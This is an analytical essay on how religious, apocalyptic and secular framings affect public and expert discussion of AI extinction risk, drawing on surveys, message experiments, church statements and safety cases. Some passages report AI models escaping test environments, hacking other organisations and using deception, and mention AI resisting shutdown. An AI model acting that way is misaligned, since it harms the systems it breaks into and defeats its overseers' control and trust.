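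## How religious framing affects public and expert discussion of AI

Few Americans call AI a god when researchers ask them what it is like. *From tools to thieves* reports on a survey in which about 1,000 people a month completed the sentence "AI is like ..." and gave a reason. The survey produced about 11,800 usable metaphors between May 2023 and August 2024, and the researchers sorted most of them into 20 groups. The most common comparisons were to a tool and a brain (10% each). Gods made up 1%, and genies, wizards and fortune tellers together made up 4%. Another 1% were characters from folklore, including the devil and fairy godmothers.

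The survey was about how AI works, not what it might do to humanity, so these figures don't measure how people talk about extinction. One person chose a god as their metaphor because "It knows everything". Another wrote that AI had a deity's knowledge but lacked the empathy to make fair decisions. The share of god metaphors rose during the survey, but the group averaged only about 12 answers a month.

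People who compared AI to a god tended to trust it more and to be more willing to use it. "God" was among the metaphors that best predicted both attitudes, even after the researchers accounted for age, gender, race and how often people used AI. But all 20 metaphors together explained only an additional three percentage points of the variation in trust. Because the researchers surveyed each person only once, they couldn't tell whether the metaphor encouraged trust or people who already trusted AI chose a flattering comparison. Many of these people apparently meant the word as a compliment, so a speaker who calls AI godlike as a warning could leave some listeners more impressed than worried.

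The researchers suggest that it is more accurate to think of AI as a "tool" than as a "god" or "genie". That was sensible advice about the chatbots of 2024, whose users often believed false answers. It works less well for a system that makes plans and carries them out, because people worry that such a system might resist being shut down, a concern that doesn't apply to ordinary tools.

No newer survey seems to have asked for metaphors on this scale, but recent focus groups suggest that films may matter more to the public than scripture. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes sessions in which Americans reacted to messages about AI risk. In August, participants brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*, partly because the script had mentioned Hollywood and science fiction. But in the earlier survey,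 8% of people also compared AI to a robot, some of them to the Terminator. Fewer people chose gods, genies and folklore characters combined.

### Beliefs about the end of the world

Literal beliefs about the end of the world are much more common than religious metaphors for AI. For *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*, Billet, White and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,409 Americans after six pilot studies with 2,079 people. The sample included Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. About a third of respondents expected the world to end within their lifetime.

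Matthew Billet explained in DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that some of these people expect human extinction, some the collapse of civilisation and some a transformation that leads to utopia. Others picture a comet destroying the planet. The study therefore measured five beliefs: how soon the end will come, whether humans will cause it, whether a divine or supernatural force will cause it, how much influence the person has over it, and whether it will be good or bad.

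The researchers then randomly assigned each participant one type of global risk to read about: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological, which included AI. Participants rated how severe the risk was and how much harm from it they could tolerate. They also said whether they would support extreme measures against it, such as martial law or spending a huge part of the national budget. The table combines results from Petrova (2026), from *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* and from UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?*.

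| Belief about the end of the world | How people with this belief responded to the risk |
|---|---|
| It will come soon | Saw more danger and gave more support to extreme measures |
| Humans will cause it | Saw more danger and gave more support to extreme measures |
| A divine force will cause it | Gave less support to extreme measures |
| I can influence it | Accepted dramatic action by government more readily |
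| It will turn out to be good | Tolerated more risk, but also gave more support to extreme measures |

Billet and colleagues found the last result puzzling, since people who look forward to the end have little reason to prevent it. Perhaps some of these people welcome any kind of upheaval.

People were randomly assigned a risk to read about, which stopped them from choosing one they already cared about. Belief in a divine end was not randomly assigned, so the links between belief and response are correlations. Living through a flood, for example, might lead someone both to expect the end and to fear climate change. Cause and effect could also run the other way, if fear of AI leads someone to conclude that humans will soon destroy the world. The links remained after the researchers adjusted for neuroticism, conservatism, religious fundamentalism and belief in conspiracies, but they could not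 adjust for everything. To show that the beliefs cause the responses, they would need to change people's beliefs, for example by giving them different passages about who will bring the end.

Only about 280 people would have read about technological risks, a category that combined AI with disinformation. The study also examined people's beliefs rather than their exposure to religious language, and hearing an atheist engineer say "apocalypse" probably won't convince anyone that God is responsible for AI.

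Believers and unbelievers may understand the word "apocalypse" differently. *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity* reviews the evidence on end-times belief and climate attitudes and calls it mixed. It cites a study of mostly young evangelical students for whom the apocalypse meant the possibility of renewal rather than outright destruction. A campaigner who warned these students of an "AI apocalypse" might be describing something they expect to turn out well.

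### Experiments that change the message

*Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how people discuss risk in public, reports that in 2023 the editors of *Nature* asked people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. Many critics also worry that stories about extinction distract people from present harms such as bias and misinformation.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about either AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read none.

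People who read about existential threats rated AI as more capable of causing them, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their concern about present harms did not consistently fall. In the second experiment, they rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, which could easily have been due to chance. Participants generally thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, whatever they had read.

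This is good evidence that worrying about one thing does not make readers worry less about another. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because a parliament with time for only one AI bill has to choose what to put in it.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments can't settle how religious language affects readers, because the researchers deliberately kept the style the same. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would read about different subjects in similar prose. To test religious framing, researchers would need to describe the same danger in several vocabularies.

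Campaigners have studied which dangers make people want to act. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages about jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk on 1,063 Americans. Each participant saw four messages at a time, 15 times, and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. A message's theme made more difference than its style, such as whether it told a story or appealed to a consensus.

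The method only ranks messages against each other, so the lowest-ranked message may still persuade people. Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result partly with terror management theory, arguing that a slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" makes people defend themselves against the thought of death. That theory's main experiments have replicated badly, so a simpler explanation is more likely. People already worry about their jobs and children, but nobody has yet encountered a superintelligence.

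The Engagious focus groups suggest that describing a real event can make people take warnings of catastrophe more seriously. In July 2026, Engagious told participants that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious instead described the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked other organisations and used deception. Most participants had not heard of it and many were horrified. They no longer dismissed future catastrophes as scaremongering.

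Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time, including adding the admission that the danger sounds like science fiction, so the incident may not be the only reason for the improvement. Focus groups are also small, and these were meant to find persuasive arguments for safety rules. Still, the participants were equally skeptical of promises. They did not believe what Engagious calls "miraculous claims" about health, food and the economy, or the promise, also made in Andreessen's essay, that AI would be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children.

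Tests of frightening climate messages have given mixed results. In *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer gave 97 students an article on global warming that ended with either terrible consequences or possible solutions. The frightening ending made students more sceptical about global warming if they believed strongly that the world is just. The sample was small, but the result is interesting because religious apocalypses satisfy a sense of justice by sparing the righteous, whereas climate change and extinction by AI spare nobody for being good.

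Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) compared 11 kinds of climate message among 59,440 people in 63 countries. Gloomy messages made people most willing to share information on social media. None of the 11 made people do more of a tedious task that paid for planting trees. If warnings about AI work the same way, an alarming one could spread widely without leading many people to act.

None of these experiments separates religious words from alarming content, and no published test of AI messages appears to either. A new study could follow the example of *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), which sorts human-like descriptions into categories such as emotion ("the model cares about") and intention ("the model wants"), and surveys people before and after they encounter such language. Researchers could give everyone the same facts about an AI system and the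 same probability of disaster, but call the system "godlike" for one group, "a demon" for another and "far more capable than any human" for a third. They could then ask participants how dangerous they think the system is, how far they trust the speaker and whether they would support a particular law. The wording might well shift these answers in different directions, since a word can make a danger more vivid but the speaker less credible.

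### How people received Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic shows that a warning in plain words can spread widely. Coxon posted it on X on 8 September 2026, and it reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). Two days later the count had passed 150 million (Forlini, 2026).

Earlier resignations had attracted far less attention. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he posted that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2026) calls his post nearly identical to Coxon's, but Leike's drew only 6.1 million views. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, his post warning that "the world is in peril" reached about a million views in 48 hours.

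Sharma's letter drew on a spiritual book, and Gizmodo spent part of its coverage on the book's authors, who write under a shared pseudonym and have links to a centre for philosophy and religion. Anyone who uses religious sources in a warning might fear this response, because the reader learns about the authors instead of the danger. But the difference in reach can't be due mainly to vocabulary, because Leike also wrote plainly and had about a twenty-fifth of Coxon's audience.

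Timing is a better explanation. In the summer before Coxon resigned, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems. Readers of Coxon's post had just seen the kind of event that had persuaded people in the focus groups. View counts are also a poor measure of agreement, since people share posts they find ridiculous.

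Some responses to Coxon's warning were practical. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, also backed the warning and added that the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

Critics' suspicion of the post did not depend on religious language. Sceptics have long thought that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products seem all-powerful, and Coxon denied that the post was a "marketing stunt". Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reported that he had left two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he no longer gained from a higher valuation. Forlini complained of "another doomsday AI post" that left the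 public anxious without telling them what to do.

An accusation of belonging to a cult is harder to answer than either of these objections, because someone in a cult would sound much the same when denying it. Coxon could answer the first objection by citing the date on a share agreement, and anyone can answer the second by proposing a law.

Writers still used religious vocabulary when reporting plainly worded warnings. Forlini wrote of "doomsday", and Fortune described an "AI apocalypse narrative".

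### Do researchers keep quiet to avoid ridicule?

*Big bang, low bar* also describes a 2023 Washington Post article about students' interest in AI risk, which quoted critics who said that claims of extinction "sound closer to a religion than research". A young scientist who reads this might decide to work on something else. The philosopher Huw Price has described a similar "reputation trap" around cold fusion, a proposed energy source that most physicists reject. Scientists who take a ridiculed idea seriously risk their reputations, so few examine it, and the lack of serious work then seems to justify the ridicule.

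It is not clear how many AI researchers are in this position, because no large survey seems to have asked them. The Center for AI Safety did think that experts could find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and in May 2023 it published a one-sentence statement that it said might make this easier. The statement called for preventing extinction from AI to be a global priority, alongside dangers like nuclear war and pandemics. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It contains no religious words, and its comparison of AI with two familiar dangers gave signatories a respectable way to talk about extinction.

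*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 1,321 AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median probability of 5% and an average of 16.2% that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control. If researchers who give high estimates in surveys say much less about the risk in public, they might fear ridicule, or they might not consider a 5% guess worth announcing.

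The pressure could instead fall on sceptics inside companies where most people take extinction seriously. An employee who thinks the danger is nonsense may not want to say so to colleagues who chant about AGI at parties. Studies of self-censorship among AI researchers should therefore include sceptics too.

Fear of ridicule probably matters less than it did in 2014, when many researchers laughed at Elon Musk for comparing AI development to summoning a demon. Since then, the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament have discussed the risk, and Geoffrey Hinton has won a Nobel Prize and kept warning about it. But a famous scientist near the end of a career has much less to lose than a doctoral student, so Hinton's example may not reassure the people most likely to keep quiet.

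### Churches in AI politics

Religious institutions have also entered the debate, and they mean their religious language literally. Soon after his election in May 2025, Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because of AI. Leo XIII had responded to the industrial revolution with an encyclical on workers' rights, and the new pope thought AI raised similar questions about dignity, justice and labour. He issued his own encyclical on AI a year later.

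The Vatican had already warned against idolatry, the worship of something people have made in place of God, in its January 2025 doctrinal note *Antiqua et Nova*. The note suggests that AI may be even more seductive than the idols in the Psalms, which have mouths but cannot speak, because AI at least seems to speak. Max Tegmark is criticising companies' ambition when he accuses them of trying to build an "alternative God", but when the Vatican calls something an idol, it is also telling Catholics that worshipping it is a sin.

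The same note discusses the danger of extinction in secular terms, without connecting it to the Last Judgement. Its passage on weapons reports that some researchers fear AI poses an "existential risk" to whole regions or to humanity, and says this deserves serious attention. Catholic teaching holds that nobody knows when the world will end, which gives the Vatican a reason not to present a technical forecast as prophecy.

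Churches also use secular language when they want allies. The Pontifical Academy for Life launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics with Microsoft, IBM and others in 2020. Its principles include transparency, accountability and reliability. Leaders from several world religions signed it at Hiroshima in July 2024. An atheist engineer and a Buddhist monk could both sign such a document without agreeing about God, but readers would not learn from it why the monk objects to a technology.

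American Protestants have also taken part in the debate over AI. In 2023 the Southern Baptist Convention passed a resolution that called for great care in developing and regulating AI, on the grounds that humans are the crown of God's creation. In 2025 the evangelical ministers Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wrote to President Trump in favour of AI that could cure diseases, but against smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control. Their request closely resembled that of secular campaigners, although their reasons included theology.

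These examples complicate the survey by Billet and colleagues, in which people who expected a divine end to the world gave less support to extreme measures. Evangelicals were among the most likely to expect such an end, yet some of their leaders want limits on AI. People can believe that God will end the world and still oppose a company's doing so. Church leaders may also differ from their congregations, and asking for regulation is much milder than supporting martial law. People who share a scripture can also disagree about politics, and Peter Thiel uses the Bible to argue against the same kinds of limits.

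It is also unclear whether churches change anyone's mind about AI. They have an advantage over most campaigners because many members already trust them and hear from them every week. A pollster could measure their influence by asking Catholics about AI before and after their parish discusses the encyclical, and comparing their answers with those of Catholics whose parish does not discuss it.

### Probabilities, safety cases and what they leave out

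The most common secular alternative is to state a probability, such as Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction. A number lets listeners compare the danger with others and notice when a speaker's opinion changes. Kestin and Soares used this approach to track opinion at a Harvard event in March 2026. The 89 participants gave estimates before and after a talk by Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and a discussion that included objections. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 people who knew little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs, and none raised them.

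The event had no control group, the audience had chosen to attend, and some people may have wanted to please the speaker, who is one of the study's two authors. But readers can still see what changed and by how much. If the audience had been asked before and after the event whether AI was "godlike", their answers would have been much harder to interpret.

People can easily quote risk estimates without the assumptions behind them. The Harvard audience was asked to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", but the researchers surveyed in 2023 were not. This may partly explain why the audience's median estimate before the talk was 50% and the researchers' was 5%. A newspaper that printed both figures under the heading "risk of extinction" would be comparing answers to different questions.

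A probability can also sound callous. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found Hubinger's reply more shocking than Coxon's resignation. Hubinger had estimated a danger that Hubinger's own employer was helping to create, and the headline presented the estimate as a threat. A doctor who says that an operation has a 10% chance of killing the patient is giving useful information, but the statement sounds very different if the patient never agreed to the operation.

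Insurers would assess the risk of human extinction by multiplying its probability by the size of the loss. A 10% chance of killing about eight billion people gives an expected loss of 800 million lives, which shows why even a small probability matters. But the certain death of a tenth of humanity would give the same figure, and the survivors could rebuild. The calculation leaves out the end of everything people hoped to pass on, which religious stories about the last days treat as the main point.

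Engineers have another alternative, the safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people in 1988. In a 2024 report, Joshua Clymer and colleagues described how AI companies could write them. A company might argue that its system is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, or that the system would behave well even if it could cause one. Each argument needs different evidence, and critics can dispute a specific step in the safety case instead of arguing about whether its writers sound like prophets.

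A safety case can still become a ritual. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people who prepared it assumed from the start that the plane was safe. AI companies have a stronger motive to make the same assumption because they want to release their products. Few outsiders could check hundreds of pages of technical argument.

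Even an excellent safety case would not replace everything that religious language does. It covers one system and one use, so it can't be used to decide whether companies should race to build a superintelligence, or who has the right to take the risk for everyone else. Engineers can describe the chance that a machine escapes control without saying whether anybody should want the machine. The Vatican's warning about idols and Zuckerberg's distaste for talk of creating God both address the question of whether to want it.
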